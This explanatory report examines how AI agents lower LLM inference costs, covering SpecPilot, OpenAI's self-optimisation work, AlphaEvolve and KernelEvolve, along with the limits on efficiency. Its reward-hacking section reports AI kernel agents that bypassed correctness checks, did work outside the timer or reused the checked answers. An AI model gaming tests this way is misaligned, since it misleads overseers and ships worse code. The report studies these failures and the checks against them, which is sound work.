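The batched rows matter more for anyone who serves many users. With SpecPilot, a lone user of Qwen3.8-27B on an H100 gets 416 tokens a second. When 24 people share the chip, using a version of the model with 8-bit weights, each gets 215, or 5,160 in total. At 3 dollars an hour, a million tokens cost about 2 dollars for the lone user and 16 cents for the group. Large operators already batch requests, so SpecPilot lowers their cost from 30 cents with stock software to 16. A tenfold speed-up for a single request mostly benefits people who run a model alone or pay extra for speed.

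The two cases also need different methods. In the third round, the agents introduced a rough check of the draft before the exact one, which nearly doubled the number of tokens accepted per exact pass. With a batch of requests, the same rough check on Qwen3.8-27B made the server 13 percent slower, because the chip had no spare computing capacity for the extra work. The gains with batches came from choosing more carefully which tokens to check.

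On the H100 with one request, the gains shrank each round. Compounding the gains from the changes the controller accepted gives about 43 percent for the first round, 26 percent for the second and 15 percent for the third. The first round took 28 hours of chip time and 26 code changes. The next two rounds together gained about as much, 45 percent, but took 57 hours and 103 changes.

The agents' memory of earlier discoveries made each new system easier to improve, even as further gains on any one system became harder to find. When the agents moved to the RTX PRO 6000, porting those discoveries was enough to make the system 1.92 times as fast as the stock version, and further work raised that to 2.44 times.

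The 13 completed rounds took 164 hours and used 530 hours of chip time, which would cost about 1,600 dollars at the same rate. The controller accepted 54 of the 486 changes, or one in nine. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Li and colleagues do not report what its tokens cost, which may well be the larger part of the search cost.

The search could pay for itself even at a small scale. One of the batched experiments used 86 hours of chip time and made the server 1.85 times as fast on unseen requests. Renting one H100 for a year costs about 26,000 dollars, and with the speed-up the same work would cost about 12,000 dollars less. An operator with a single busy chip would break even within a year if the agents' tokens cost less than about 11,800 dollars.

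SpecPilot used Opus 5.5, a strong and expensive model, to make much smaller models cheaper to run. The savings did not make Opus 5.5 cheaper to run, as they would have to in an efficiency-only loop.

### Why a speed score invites cheating

The third assumption, that checking takes little compute, can fail even for lossless kernels, where it looks safest. A search selects the program that scores highest, and a program that skips the calculation runs faster than any that does it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

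In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models wrote kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and improved them over many generations. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over ordinary code. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outsiders could not reproduce the gains. Sakana then admitted that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels bypass the correctness check. The newsletter Import AI (2025) still described some of the other results as impressive. Sakana's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, introduces a stricter benchmark and criticises existing ones for exploitable loopholes and too little variety in their tests.

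Agents can still find ways around better tests. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kernels with the limits of the hardware, reports that agents did work where the timer did not count it, or reused an answer from the correctness check during the timed runs. The benchmark now uses a protected environment, changes the inputs at random between checks and clears the chip's cache before each timed run.

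Longer searches may make reward hacking worse. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes experiments with three leading models, in which the agents could see one set of tests but not another. In 73.8 percent of the kernel optimisations, the score improved on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones. The share of reward hacking in the experiments rose from 26.4 percent after 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8 percent after 100. Some of this may be overfitting, where a program suits the visible tests by accident, but an operator who adopted the program would lose money either way. Having the agents criticise their own work cut the figure for kernels by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. On other programming tasks it gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made things worse.

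*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Agents rewrote the software around themselves, and the researchers kept the versions with the best grades on research tasks. Later versions cheated less on 38 kernel problems that were not used in the grading. The study does not identify which rewrites caused the change, so nobody can yet use this result as a safeguard.

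### Token forcing and FpSan

Checking that a change is lossless is harder than it sounds. Rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then read quite differently, so a test that required identical text would reject good systems. A test of benchmark accuracy could pass a slightly damaged model, because small amounts of damage can't be distinguished from noise in the scores.

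Li and colleagues check the new system's output with token forcing. They feed the output to the original software as if it were a prompt, and see at each position whether the original would have chosen the same token. Even the original software's own output fails this check on 0.72 percent of tokens, nearly always where the leading candidates were almost tied. SpecPilot rejects a system if its disagreement rate is more than half a percentage point above the original's, allowing for chance. It also rejects a system that has more large disagreements than the original, after an audit to remove those with a harmless explanation. The check takes fairly little time because the chip can process a finished text all at once, as in prefill.

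To test the method, the researchers damaged two working systems on purpose. They slightly raised the score of every seventh token in the vocabulary, but only after an answer had passed 2,048 tokens. Answers in the agents' development tests stop at that length, so only the final test, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens, could reveal the fault. On Qwen3.8-27B:

| | Change in benchmark accuracy (95% interval) | Tokens that disagree with the original |
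|---|---|---|
| Lossless system | −0.3 points (−1.6 to +0.7) | 0.73% |
| Damaged system | −1.6 points (−3.6 to +0.3) | 2.0% |

The two were indistinguishable by accuracy, since both intervals include zero. The first passed token forcing and the second failed, and the audit found no explanation for 192 of the 200 large disagreements it examined. Much of the difference comes from the amount of evidence, because token forcing makes several thousand comparisons on an answer of several thousand tokens, which a benchmark only marks right or wrong. But the researchers knew what damage they had done, and a shortcut that an agent found during a search might be less obvious. The method also needs the original software as a reference, and Li and colleagues used it only where the model always picks its most likely token.

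OpenAI uses a different tool, FpSan, on individual kernels. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model at the time, rewrote the kernels in its own serving software, and that FpSan helped engineers validate them. Triton's manual for the tool, *Floating-Point Sanitizer (FpSan)*, explains how it works around the rounding problem.

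On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) can differ in the last digit. FpSan turns each number into an integer and has the kernel add and multiply the integers, starting again from zero when a total gets too large, like a car's odometer. The results are meaningless as numbers, but integer sums come out the same in any order. Two kernels that carry out the same formula should therefore give identical results, while a kernel that uses a wrong input or leaves out a step will usually give a different one.

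FpSan does not test rounding errors or the handling of infinities, and it cannot replace a separate check that parallel parts of a program wait for one another. It also does not detect the loss of precision when a kernel converts between two formats of the same size, so a kernel that did this could pass while giving slightly worse answers. According to the manual, users should also run ordinary numerical tests.

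### Proofs before benchmarks

Mathematical proof can do some of the checking before a candidate uses any chip time. In *AutoAssumption*, Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 89 published algorithms as proofs that Lean, a program for checking mathematics, could verify. The algorithms came from speculative decoding, weight pruning (removing weights that matter little) and cache eviction (discarding parts of the key-value cache to save memory). Each proof lists the assumptions the algorithm relies on. An agent changes one assumption, redoes the steps that depend on it and writes the new program. Lean checks the new proof before any benchmark runs.

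The system found a better variant of each of the 26 algorithms it started from, though the smallest gains were within the noise. The best eviction variant scored 75.7 on a test of long documents, compared with 74.1 for the best published method that the researchers ran. The best speculative decoding variant was faster than its parent with one request but 11.7 percent slower with 32, so its benefit for a busy server is again doubtful.

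Sadalski and colleagues also compared their method, AutoAssumption, with two systems that edit programs directly, OpenEvolve (an open-source version of AlphaEvolve) and AIDE. Each system used Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and could benchmark ten algorithms. Over three runs, AutoAssumption averaged 79.3 points, OpenEvolve 79.7 and AIDE 78.5. Using proofs therefore did not lead to better algorithms, but it made the results vary less. AutoAssumption's best and worst runs differed by 1.3 points, compared with 2.5 for OpenEvolve and 7.1 for AIDE.

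How useful a proof is depends on the kind of algorithm. For speculative decoding, a proof can show that the output has exactly the same probabilities as the large model's. For cache eviction, it can show that the server uses less memory but not whether the model still answers well, which Sadalski and colleagues say only a benchmark can measure. A person also has to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one engineers care about.

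### A search for 40 dollars

Where proofs cannot settle whether answers are still good, a search can at least make the benchmark cheap to run. One of the cheapest searches on record tried to reduce the number of tokens used per task. A common way to get better answers to hard problems is to have a model attempt each one many times and take a majority vote. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Improving LLMs*, had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, look for a better way to divide effort among the attempts. It wrote small programs that decide when to start another attempt, continue or abandon an existing one, or stop and answer. The search took five rounds and 160 minutes, and cost $39.90.

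Testing each program by running the models would have been far more expensive, so the researchers generated 128 attempts at every problem beforehand. They stored the attempts in pieces of 500 tokens, along with the answer the model would have given after each piece. A candidate program could then make its decisions by reading the stored attempts. The 40 dollars does not appear to include the cost of generating the attempts.

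On contest mathematics problems not used in the search, the winning program used 69.5 percent fewer tokens than a vote among 64 attempts, with the same average accuracy across four small Qwen models. But a vote among 64 attempts is a wasteful baseline. An existing hand-made method, which samples attempts one at a time and stops when enough of them agree, already used about half as many tokens as the vote. The program used about 35 percent fewer tokens than that method on average, but slightly more on one of the four models. Average accuracy was equal only because a gain of about four points on one model offset losses of 0.4 to 1.7 points on the others.

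The search also needed a guard against overfitting. Without one, the agent wrote programs with up to ten adjustable settings and tuned them to the search problems. Such a program used far fewer tokens, but accuracy fell from 53.1 to 49.0 percent. Zheng and colleagues therefore required each program to have a single setting, where a higher value uses more tokens. *From Pareto to Preference* (2026) describes a follow-up that reuses earlier searches when a user wants a different balance of accuracy, speed and cost, much as SpecPilot reuses its memory.

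### Changes with no cheap test

A laboratory cannot check some improvements against stored attempts or a reference copy of the output. A quantized model's text, for example, is bound to differ from the original's, so testers have to judge whether it is still as good. Suppose the new version spoils one answer in 10,000. A tester who wants a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure has to examine about 30,000 answers. That is affordable for a small model, but for the system in the thought experiment, at 30,000 dollars an answer, it would cost 900 million dollars. A laboratory could test on shorter tasks or compare the probabilities of individual tokens, but it would then have to trust that small differences there do no harm in a long piece of research.

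New architectures are the hardest case because the model does not exist until someone trains it. A laboratory can train a small version first, but the results may not hold at full size, and a search that optimises for the small version can overfit to it, just as the kernel agents overfitted to their visible tests. AlphaEvolve's evaluator can include training a model if the run takes no more than roughly 100 hours of computing. Novikov and colleagues leave out tasks that need manual experiments.

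Draft models are an exception. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the size and structure of its own draft model. A draft model is small enough to train many times. The large model checks every token the draft model proposes, so the evaluator mainly has to measure speed.

The large model has no such shortcut. SpecPilot's agents produced 486 changes in 164 hours, or about three an hour. If each change had been a new architecture that needed a 100-day training run, testing them one after another would have taken 133 years.

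## What companies have saved by setting models to work on their own systems

SpecPilot's savings did not make the model behind them cheaper to run. In July 2026, however, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had lowered its own costs. Google and Meta have also used AI systems to work on the software behind their services. These results test the second assumption, that an AI system can find improvements that human experts have not found, on some of the world's largest computer systems. But the companies are describing their own products, and they often publish a percentage without saying how they measured it.

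### GPT-5.6 Sol on its own servers

OpenAI divides incoming requests among regions, then among the copies of the model in a cluster, and finally among the chips and cores that run each copy. If any of these divisions is uneven, some chips sit idle while requests queue for others, which wastes a lot of computing in a large service. GPT-5.6 Sol, working through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, analysed live traffic, found imbalances that engineers had overlooked and tested new ways of routing requests. OpenAI says that this "dramatically reduced" its serving costs but gives no figure.

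The model also rewrote the kernels, looking for steps in the forward pass that the chips could do in advance, do in parallel or skip. OpenAI had trained it to write kernels in Triton and Gluon, two programming languages the company maintains. These rewrites and the model's other kernel improvements lowered the end-to-end cost of serving by 20 percent.

For speculative decoding, GPT-5.6 Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the design of its draft model. It also started the training runs, monitored them, and stepped in when hardware failed or training became unstable. OpenAI says this work improved token-generation efficiency by more than 15 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol also chose batching and cache management settings for each kind of workload. Engineers had relied on rules of thumb for these settings because there are too many combinations to test by hand. OpenAI gives no figure for the gain from this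 work.

A 20 percent cut in cost means a dollar buys 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as much output. The 15 percent gain presumably means 1.15 times as many tokens from the same computing, which lowers the cost of each token by 13 percent. Multiplying the two increases gives about 1.44 times the output per dollar, or a 30 percent lower cost.

That multiplication is valid only if the 20 percent doesn't already include the better draft model. Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, suggests in *The Work Now Within Reach* that it doesn't, since she credits the 15 percent to "additional improvements". The multiplication also assumes that generating tokens accounts for the whole bill, but a draft model doesn't speed up prefill.

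| Assumption | Output per dollar | Cost compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 percent already includes the draft model | 1.25 times | 80% |
| The gains are separate, and generation is half the remaining cost | 1.34 times | 75% |
| The gains are separate, and generation is the whole cost | 1.44 times | 70% |

The middle row is probably closest, but OpenAI has not published how its costs divide between the two phases.

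It is harder to say how much of the gain came from the model. OpenAI does not say what its costs were at the start, how many engineers worked with GPT-5.6 Sol or what the experiments cost. According to the July post, the model rewrote the kernels "autonomously", while Friar writes more cautiously that it "helped improve" the software. Engineers also improve serving software without such help, as Nvidia's did for DeepSeek V4, so some of the 20 percent might have come anyway, but later. To measure the model's contribution, OpenAI would need to compare two groups of engineers working on similar parts of its software, one with the model and one without. It has not reported such a comparison.

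### The GPT-5.5 gain three months earlier

OpenAI had made a similar announcement in April. Before GPT-5.5, its software split the requests on each chip into a fixed number of chunks, so that large and small requests could share the chip's cores. No fixed number suits every mix of requests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), Codex analysed several weeks of traffic and wrote rules that divide the work to suit the mix, and the software then generated tokens more than 20 percent faster.

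The baseline was a fixed number of chunks, a simple setting that a good engineer would expect to improve on after studying the traffic for a few weeks. The result shows that nobody at OpenAI had done so yet, but it doesn't show that an engineer couldn't have.

It is also hard to tell how much money the gain saved. If each chip produced 20 percent more tokens in total, the cost of a token fell by about 17 percent. But OpenAI reports a higher speed, and a server can generate text faster for each user without producing more in total, as DeepSeek's did with its newer drafter.

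Prices don't show how much companies have saved this way. GPT-5.5 cost customers more per token than GPT-5.4, even though OpenAI served it with the faster software. In late July, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* announced that GPT-5.6 Luna, the company's cheapest model in that family, would cost 80 percent less. Customers could then buy five times as many Luna tokens for a dollar, while GPT-5.6 Sol's two measured gains could explain only 1.44 times as many. OpenAI attributed the cuts to years of improvements. A company can also lower a price to win customers, even if its costs haven't changed.

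### Why a 23 percent faster kernel saved 1 percent

Google published its first results of this kind in May 2025, and they show why it matters whether a figure covers one part of a system or the whole. AlphaEvolve worked on a kernel that multiplies large matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. These matrices don't fit in a chip's fast memory, so the kernel cuts them into tiles. AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule for choosing the tile size. It left the multiplication itself unchanged, so a bad rule could slow the kernel down but not make its results wrong.

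The comparison was fair because expert engineers had written the old rule. Novikov and colleagues also used only half of the matrix shapes from real users for the search and kept the other half for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average but cut Gemini's training time by only 1 percent.

The computer architect Gene Amdahl explained this kind of gap in 1967. If a part takes up a share p of the total time, and that part becomes s times as fast, then

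overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

The speedup s for the Gemini kernel is 1.23, so the kernel takes 1 ÷ 1.23 = 81.3 percent of its former time, a saving of 18.7 percent. That saving shortened the whole training run by 1 percent, so the kernel must have taken 0.01 ÷ 0.187, or about 5 percent, of the total time. Even if AlphaEvolve had reduced the kernel's running time to zero, training would have been only about 5 percent shorter.

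The table gives the overall speed-up for parts of different sizes.

| Share of the total time | Part runs 1.23 times as fast | Part runs 1.8 times as fast | Part takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| 25% | 1.05 | 1.13 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.29 | 2.00 |

Even a 1 percent saving is worth having, because on a 100-day training run it frees all the chips for a full day.

By the same formula, if kernels account for 80 percent of the cost of serving, GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to make them 1.33 times as fast on average to cut OpenAI's whole bill by 20 percent. If kernels account for only half of the cost, it would have had to make them 1.67 times as fast. The July result is therefore a much bigger achievement than cutting the cost of a single kernel by 20 percent, provided that OpenAI measured the whole bill and nothing else changed in the meantime.

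AlphaEvolve's largest gain on a kernel was a speedup of up to 32.5 percent for FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the attention calculation, as Novikov and colleagues reported in Google's announcement. This result is more relevant to inference costs, because the kernel belonged to a model that Google serves on a large scale. AlphaEvolve edited low-level compiler output, which engineers seldom touch because compilers already optimise it heavily. It compared every candidate with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

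If attention took a quarter of that model's running time, the whole model would run about 6.5 percent faster. Novikov and colleagues do not give the actual share, so the saving in serving costs is unknown.

### Expert code on a new chip

OpenAI has published one direct comparison between AI-written and expert-written kernels. The kernels ran on Jalapeño, OpenAI's first self-designed chip, which is built for inference. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that on selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks of GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, the AI-written kernels were 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by OpenAI's experts.

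OpenAI points out that these figures are for the selected blocks, not the full model. If the blocks took half the running time, the model would run 1.2 to 1.29 times as fast. OpenAI doesn't say how it selected the blocks, and it may have picked the ones where the AI-written code did best.

The experts' code may also have been a weak baseline, because Jalapeño was a new chip and engineers had had far less time to learn it than Nvidia's chips. OpenAI does not say how long its experts spent on their versions. Even so, the result is useful evidence for the second assumption, because OpenAI had to get the new chip's software ready quickly and the AI-written code was the better code available. The team also used Codex and a newer model, GPT-Astra, to get three models outside the chip's original plan running at high performance within two months.

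AI systems also helped to design Jalapeño by exploring designs, shortening the cycle of testing and checking, and improving the arithmetic circuits. The team went from a first design to one ready for manufacture in nine months. On public models, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at its peak as the Nvidia systems that OpenAI compared it with. AI's share of that advantage can't be determined, because the advantage also comes from people's decisions to design the chip around language models from the start. OpenAI planned to begin using Jalapeño in its data centres by the end of 2026, so the August figures are test results and don't measure savings on customers' requests.

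### What AlphaEvolve recovered across Google's computers

The best-measured result at Google is much smaller in percentage terms. Google's scheduling system, Borg, assigns each computing job to a machine. If a machine runs out of memory while many of its processor cores are free, those cores are stranded because no new job fits. AlphaEvolve searched for a better way to score the machines, so that Borg's placements would strand less capacity.

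The result is a formula of a few lines that compares how much of a machine's free memory and free processing power a job would use. Google tested it in a simulator built from past workloads, then on recent workloads not used in the search, and then deployed it everywhere. Measurements after deployment matched the simulator. The formula recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide, and by May 2025 Google had been using it for more than a year.

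The 0.7 percent is for the whole fleet, not for one kernel, so it would be worth 70 million dollars a year to a company that spends 10 billion dollars a year on computing. Borg considers only machines that have room for the job, so a poor formula could waste capacity but not break anything. The evidence is unusually good for this field. Of the AI-driven systems for managing computer clusters that *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) compares, AlphaEvolve is the only one with a reported use in production. The recovered capacity is general computing, though, so it does not lower the number of operations that Gemini needs per token.

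AlphaEvolve's first contribution to Google's own AI chips shows why savings should be compared with what would have happened without the AI system. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. But the software tools used later in the design process independently found the same simplification, so Google would have had it anyway. For most published savings, nobody has been able to make this comparison.

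A year later, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had gone from a pilot project to a regular tool for designing TPUs. The next generation of TPUs includes one of its circuits, which Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean called counterintuitive. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding what a cache should discard, a task that had previously taken people months of intensive work. It also changed how Google's database Spanner tidies its files, which cut the extra data Spanner writes to storage for each request by 20 percent. Compiler ideas from its work reduced the storage space software takes up by nearly 9 percent.

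The update gives no new figure for the cost of training or serving Gemini. The storage savings reduce Google's costs, but they provide little evidence about whether language models are getting cheaper to run.

Some of Google's customers report far larger gains from AlphaEvolve than Google does. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the software company Schrödinger made its models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast in both training and use. A likely explanation is that Google's engineers had already made most of the easy improvements to Gemini, while the customers had not done so for their models.

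### Kernels that nobody had time to write

Meta has a different problem from OpenAI. It has thousands of kernels that its experts will never have time to tune. Its most important models choose which advertisements to show, and it runs more than 1,500 of them on chips from Nvidia, AMD and its own MTIA line. Each combination of operation, model and chip may need its own kernel. An expert needs two to eight weeks to write one for a given kind of chip, and a new generation of chips arrives every 12 to 18 months.

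Meta's engineering blog post *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes an AI system that does this work. An engineer names the operation, the chip and the performance goal. The system looks up documents about the hardware, writes candidate kernels, tests them and improves the best ones until it reaches the goal, uses up its budget or stops making progress. The documents are essential for MTIA, because Meta keeps that chip's programming details private and language models have not been trained on code for it.

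KernelEvolve raised the number of requests that an advertising model called Andromeda handles on Nvidia chips by more than 60 percent, which would cut the computing cost of each request by at least 37 percent. Meta measured this gain against a version that already used highly optimised kernels, including Nvidia's libraries and the compiler in PyTorch, the standard software for building AI models. On MTIA chips, KernelEvolve raised the training speed of another advertising model by more than 25 percent. Both gains are for whole models, and the first is larger than any that OpenAI or Google has reported for a whole system.

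Results for single kernels vary much more. Meta's technical paper, also called *KernelEvolve* (2025), reports speed-ups of up to 17 times, but the comparison is with ordinary PyTorch code. The largest was for a single operation on MTIA, where the standard software is least mature. One detailed test used a convolution, an operation that slides a small filter along a sequence of data. A known way to run it faster is to reshape the data so that a better-tuned routine can handle it.

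| Chip | Speed-up over the ordinary routine | Speed-up over the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2.30 | 1.62 |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Meta MTIA v3 | 6.54 | 4.71 |

On the AMD chip, nearly all of the advantage disappears when the baseline is the best an informed programmer could write. The new H100 kernel works well only on inputs of roughly the size Meta uses. On a much larger input, which the search had not targeted, it ran at half the speed of the trick. Meta's software switches back to the standard routine in such cases. Batch size mattered again for a different model's kernel, which was 2 to 2.6 times as fast as PyTorch with small batches but only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast with large ones.

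Meta's blog post says that the system's kernels exceed those of human experts, while the paper describes them as "competitive" with expert work and puts more emphasis on the reduction in time from weeks to hours.

The difference hardly matters to Meta, because a kernel as good as an expert's is valuable when no expert would have had time to write it. The second assumption therefore holds in practice at Meta, but mostly because AI labour is cheap and plentiful. A laboratory with fewer kernels and plenty of experts would gain less. The thought experiment requires a stronger version of the assumption, in which the system keeps finding improvements after the backlog is gone.

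Meta is also training smaller models on the records of these searches, with the measured speed of their kernels as the reward. It says better models need fewer steps to find a good kernel, which would lower the search cost, but it gives no figures.

HeyGen, which makes AI-generated video, provides a rare comparison between a model and people on the same task. *Auto-Optim* (Somov, 2026) describes how Claude Code sped up the part of a video model that turns its output into pictures. In 18 experiments on a single H100, Claude Code cut the time from 14.47 seconds to 4.79, a threefold speed-up. HeyGen's staff had earlier needed 105 experiments to reach the same speed-up.

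The agent made about four-fifths of the total saving with standard steps, such as storing numbers in fewer bits, and then stopped improving at 6.64 seconds. HeyGen added a rule that after two gains too small to matter, the agent must try a larger change to the slowest part. The agent then rewrote the way the program stores intermediate results, which cut the time to 4.82 seconds. The people who wrote the rule already knew that a large improvement was possible, though the rule didn't say how to achieve it. The agent matched the experts' result in far fewer attempts but did not beat it.

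### The report that OpenAI had halved its costs

The largest saving reported in 2026 may not have involved research done by AI. In June, The Information's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half* reported that OpenAI engineers had told colleagues about a way to cut inference costs by more than half. The source was one unnamed person who knew of the discussions. OpenAI had used the new techniques to serve people using ChatGPT without an account, and at one point needed only a couple of hundred Nvidia chips to serve them all.

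The Information could not find out what the engineers had done. It suggested quantization, better use of the key-value cache, larger batches, or sending some questions to models that need less computing. If OpenAI switched models, guests may simply have been getting answers from a cheaper and possibly worse one. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* adds that it is not known how many chips were used before the change, and that the savings may not carry over to the full product, since guests can use only a few of its features.

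Neither report says whether an AI system contributed to the discovery. The engineers may well have used Codex, as most of OpenAI's staff did by then. GPT-5.6 Sol's two measured gains together lower the bill by about 30 percent at most, so they cannot explain the halving on their own. The traffic balancing, for which OpenAI gave no figure, could have supplied the rest, but there is no evidence that it did. The halving is therefore not evidence for the second assumption. It does show that savings this large can appear when the AI system's role is unclear or absent, which is a reason to be cautious about crediting AI with every improvement a company makes while using it.

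### What a run of announcements can show

A large operator has good reason to keep running these searches. A company that spends $10 billion a year on inference would save $2 billion a year by cutting that cost 20 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol's experiments very likely cost far less than that. OpenAI's gains in April and July are also some evidence that successive searches can each pay for themselves.

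Steady savings do not show acceleration. If a company cut its costs by 20 percent every three months, its output per dollar would grow very fast, to 2.4 times its starting level in a year, but at a constant rate. Acceleration would require the savings to get larger or come closer together, and seeing that takes at least three measurements of the same thing. OpenAI's three announcements each reported a different measure: the speed of token generation in April, the cost of serving in July and the speed of selected blocks on a new chip in August.

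Repeated savings may not add up. If three models each cost 100 dollars for a certain amount of work at release and 80 dollars after tuning, the company could truthfully announce a 20 percent saving three times, even though each new model started at 100 dollars again. Part of every gain is probably lost in a similar way, because draft models need new training for each large model and Meta's kernels need rewriting for each new chip. A better rule for dividing traffic is more likely to carry over.

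The published results are also a biased sample, because companies announce the searches that worked. SpecPilot's controller rejected eight changes out of nine, and no company has published a similar count for its production systems. The announcements would therefore look much the same even if a growing share of searches were failing.

Finally, the inputs to the optimization work have been growing. OpenAI moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 between its first two announcements, so a better model was doing the work in July, and the company may also have given it more computing power. A speed-up that came from extra computing power would not be self-sustaining. In July OpenAI wrote that it was optimistic that the pace of optimization would accelerate. The company could test that forecast by publishing the monthly cost of running one fixed model on the same chips at the same speed, along with the staff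 time and computing power used to lower it.

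## How soon the savings run out

OpenAI's forecast of a faster pace and the proposal to have an expensive model lower its own running costs both depend on there still being a lot left to improve. The gap between present efficiency and the best possible depends heavily on what stays fixed. For the same weights on the same chips, engineers can calculate a limit, and SpecPilot's agents started within a factor of about 2.6 of their limit. If a laboratory can train a smaller model that does the same work, nobody knows where the limit is.

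### The limit for one model on one chip

A forward pass takes at least as long as the chip needs to read the weights and caches from memory or to do the multiplications, whichever is longer. For Llama 2 13B on eight TPU v5e chips, reading took 5 milliseconds per step with one user. A server that takes 10 milliseconds per step runs at 50 percent of its maximum speed, so perfect kernels would make it twice as fast. A server already at 80 percent could gain at most 25 percent.

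Each search speeds up the server less than the one before, even if every search removes the same share of the remaining avoidable time. Suppose a step takes 10 milliseconds and can't go below 5. If each search removes half of the avoidable time, the step goes to 7.5 milliseconds, then 6.25, then about 5.6, so the three searches make the server 33, 20 and 11 percent faster.

Engineers can sometimes reduce the minimum amount of data a model has to read per token. The W12 format stores the same weights in a quarter fewer bytes, and speculative decoding can produce several tokens each time the weights are read. But a lossless format still has to keep all the information in the weights, and speculative decoding saves reads only when its draft model guesses tokens correctly.

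A new chip can also lower the floor on running costs, especially if it has more memory bandwidth, which *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) recommends to chip designers. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. This growth helps anyone who buys new chips, but it can't be counted as a gain from a loop that is supposed to work without new chips.

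### One slow part holds back the rest

Suppose a server spends 8 milliseconds per token reading weights and 2 milliseconds on everything else. If only the reading took time, the server would produce A₁ = 125 tokens a second. If only the rest took time, it would produce A₂ = 500. The times add up, so the actual speed A follows the rule

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

which gives 100 tokens a second. The table shows what happens if engineers keep doubling the speed of the reading and leave the rest alone.

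| Speed of reading | A₁ | A | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at the start | 125 | 100 | – |
| 2 times | 250 | 167 | 67% |
| 4 times | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| 8 times | 1,000 | 333 | 33% |
| 16 times | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |
| No time at all | unlimited | 500 | 25% |

Amdahl's law gives the same numbers, but this form makes it easier to see that when two parts improve at different rates, the one that improves more slowly eventually limits the overall speed. Engineers can work on that part, as SpecPilot's agents did between rounds, but if it can't be made any faster, the server will never pass 500 tokens a second.

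Progress can therefore speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose a model's efficiency can improve at most eightfold, and the first doubling takes a year, the second six months and the third three months. Progress would accelerate for 21 months and then stop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call such episodes growth spurts. They point out that an acceleration that sustains itself at one time may not do so later, because the strength of the feedback can change.

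### A floor with a proof

Mathematicians can occasionally prove the minimum number of operations a calculation needs. The Fourier transform splits a signal of n numbers into its frequencies, and the standard fast method, published in 1965, takes about n log n operations. For six decades nobody improved on this by more than a constant factor. In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer operations, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in *The Mathocalypse*. On 24 November OpenAI proved that, in the standard model of such calculations, the transform can be done in about n times the square root of log n operations, but no fewer. Andreas Maier reported in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (December 2026) that the proof is machine-checked in Lean.

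The word "about" leaves out a constant multiplier, which matters a great deal in practice. If the old and new methods had the same constant, the saving would be a factor of √(log₂ n).

| Size of the signal | Operations saved if the constants were equal |
|---|---|
| About 1,000 numbers | 3.2 times fewer |
| About 1 million | 4.5 times fewer |
| About 1 billion | 5.5 times fewer |

A more complicated method usually has a larger constant. If the new method's constant were 5 times larger, it would use fewer operations only on signals of more than 2²⁵ numbers, or about 34 million. If it were 10 times larger, the signal would need more than 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, which is far more than any computer can store. The operation count also leaves out the time a chip spends moving numbers to and from memory. Language models mostly multiply matrices, so the result does little to reduce the cost of running them.

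The example is still useful for judging how much improvement is left. There was no floor at n log n, even though sixty years without progress had looked like good evidence of one. When experts say a program is close to optimal, it matters whether they have calculated the limit or have just stopped finding improvements.

### Smaller models with the same ability

Nobody has a similar calculation for the smallest model that can do a given job, but the record so far suggests that the present ones are much larger than they need to be. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it cost 37.50 dollars per million tokens and scored 33 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. By December 2024, according to data in Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends*, a small Microsoft model called Phi 4 scored 53 percent at 12 cents. Phi 4 was about 310 times cheaper, and better chips would explain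 a factor of about two over those 21 months. *Epoch AI's Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several benchmarks.

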